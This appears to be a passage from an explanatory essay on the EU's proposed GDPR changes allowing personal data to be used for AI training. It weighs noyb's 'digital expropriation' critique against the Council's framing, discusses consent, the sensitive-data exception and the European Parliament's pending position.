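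### "Digital expropriation" or clarification

noyb, the campaign group, rejects the Council's article. In noyb's *AI* (2026), it argues that using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, and calls this "digital expropriation". People who had never been customers of an AI company would be affected, and so would messages written decades ago. The references to the right to object add nothing, according to noyb, because that right would apply anyway. Its founder, Max Schrems, had already warned in September that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game", as reported in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

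The Council presents the change as a clarification. Its summary, which White quotes, refers to "clarifications on the lawful ground" and the need to keep appropriate safeguards. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the package would encourage innovation and reduce the cost of complying with the law. His colleague Helen McEntee said it would do so while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

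noyb goes too far when it says that training would automatically be lawful. On Cornelißen's reading, a company would still have to weigh people's interests, and Ines could still argue that hers came first. The June draft also left the GDPR's other rules in place. If the final law does the same, purpose limitation could prevent a company from training on old private messages.

But noyb has good reason to expect the article to favor companies. As Cyprus also argued in June, a court that reads in the GDPR that AI development can be a legitimate interest may look less closely at whether a particular company needs particular data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls legitimate interest a rather shaky basis for training. An explicit article would make that basis firmer, as intended. Since regulators have hardly tested the current rule in court, even a small shift could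 decide many disputes that never reach a court.

noyb also argues that the change would mainly benefit large American companies, which have the most data and the most money. That is plausible for data the companies already hold. A strict consent rule could favor them too, though, because Meta can put a question in front of hundreds of millions of users, while a European start-up that relies on web text has nobody to ask.

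### What the law would concede

The Commission writes in its explanatory text that AI development relies on data, "including personal data". This describes current practice accurately but doesn't establish that training needs personal data, and neither do the proposed articles. The articles would let a company claim a legitimate interest, but the company would still have to show that it needs the data. For most personal data, then, the law would mean only that companies don't have to ask everyone for consent first.

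The usual reason for that concession is that asking people for consent is impractical. This is convincing for scraped web pages, but much less so for users of Facebook or ChatGPT, whom the company could ask the next time they log in. The company would get less data, because fewer people would agree than now fail to object, but that doesn't make asking impractical. The Council's article nevertheless covers both situations. A narrower law could allow training without consent only where a company has no reasonable way to reach people.

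The exception for sensitive data differs in assuming that developers do not need the data but cannot always find them before training or remove them afterward. This assumption includes part of the structural argument, namely that some sensitive data will unavoidably remain in a large model. The exception would also reward developers who make removal hard, unless regulators check whether they filtered the data properly at the start.

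Spain's demand would have made it harder for companies to avoid the question of whether they needed personal data, since they would have had to explain why artificial or anonymous data were not good enough. Under the Council's version, a company can answer that question in its own files, which a regulator may never read.

The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 proposed amendments in October, according to Ströbele Romero, and they disagree sharply. The Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand says she will not compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, from the center-right European People's Party, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and cannot begin negotiating the final text with the Council until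 it does.
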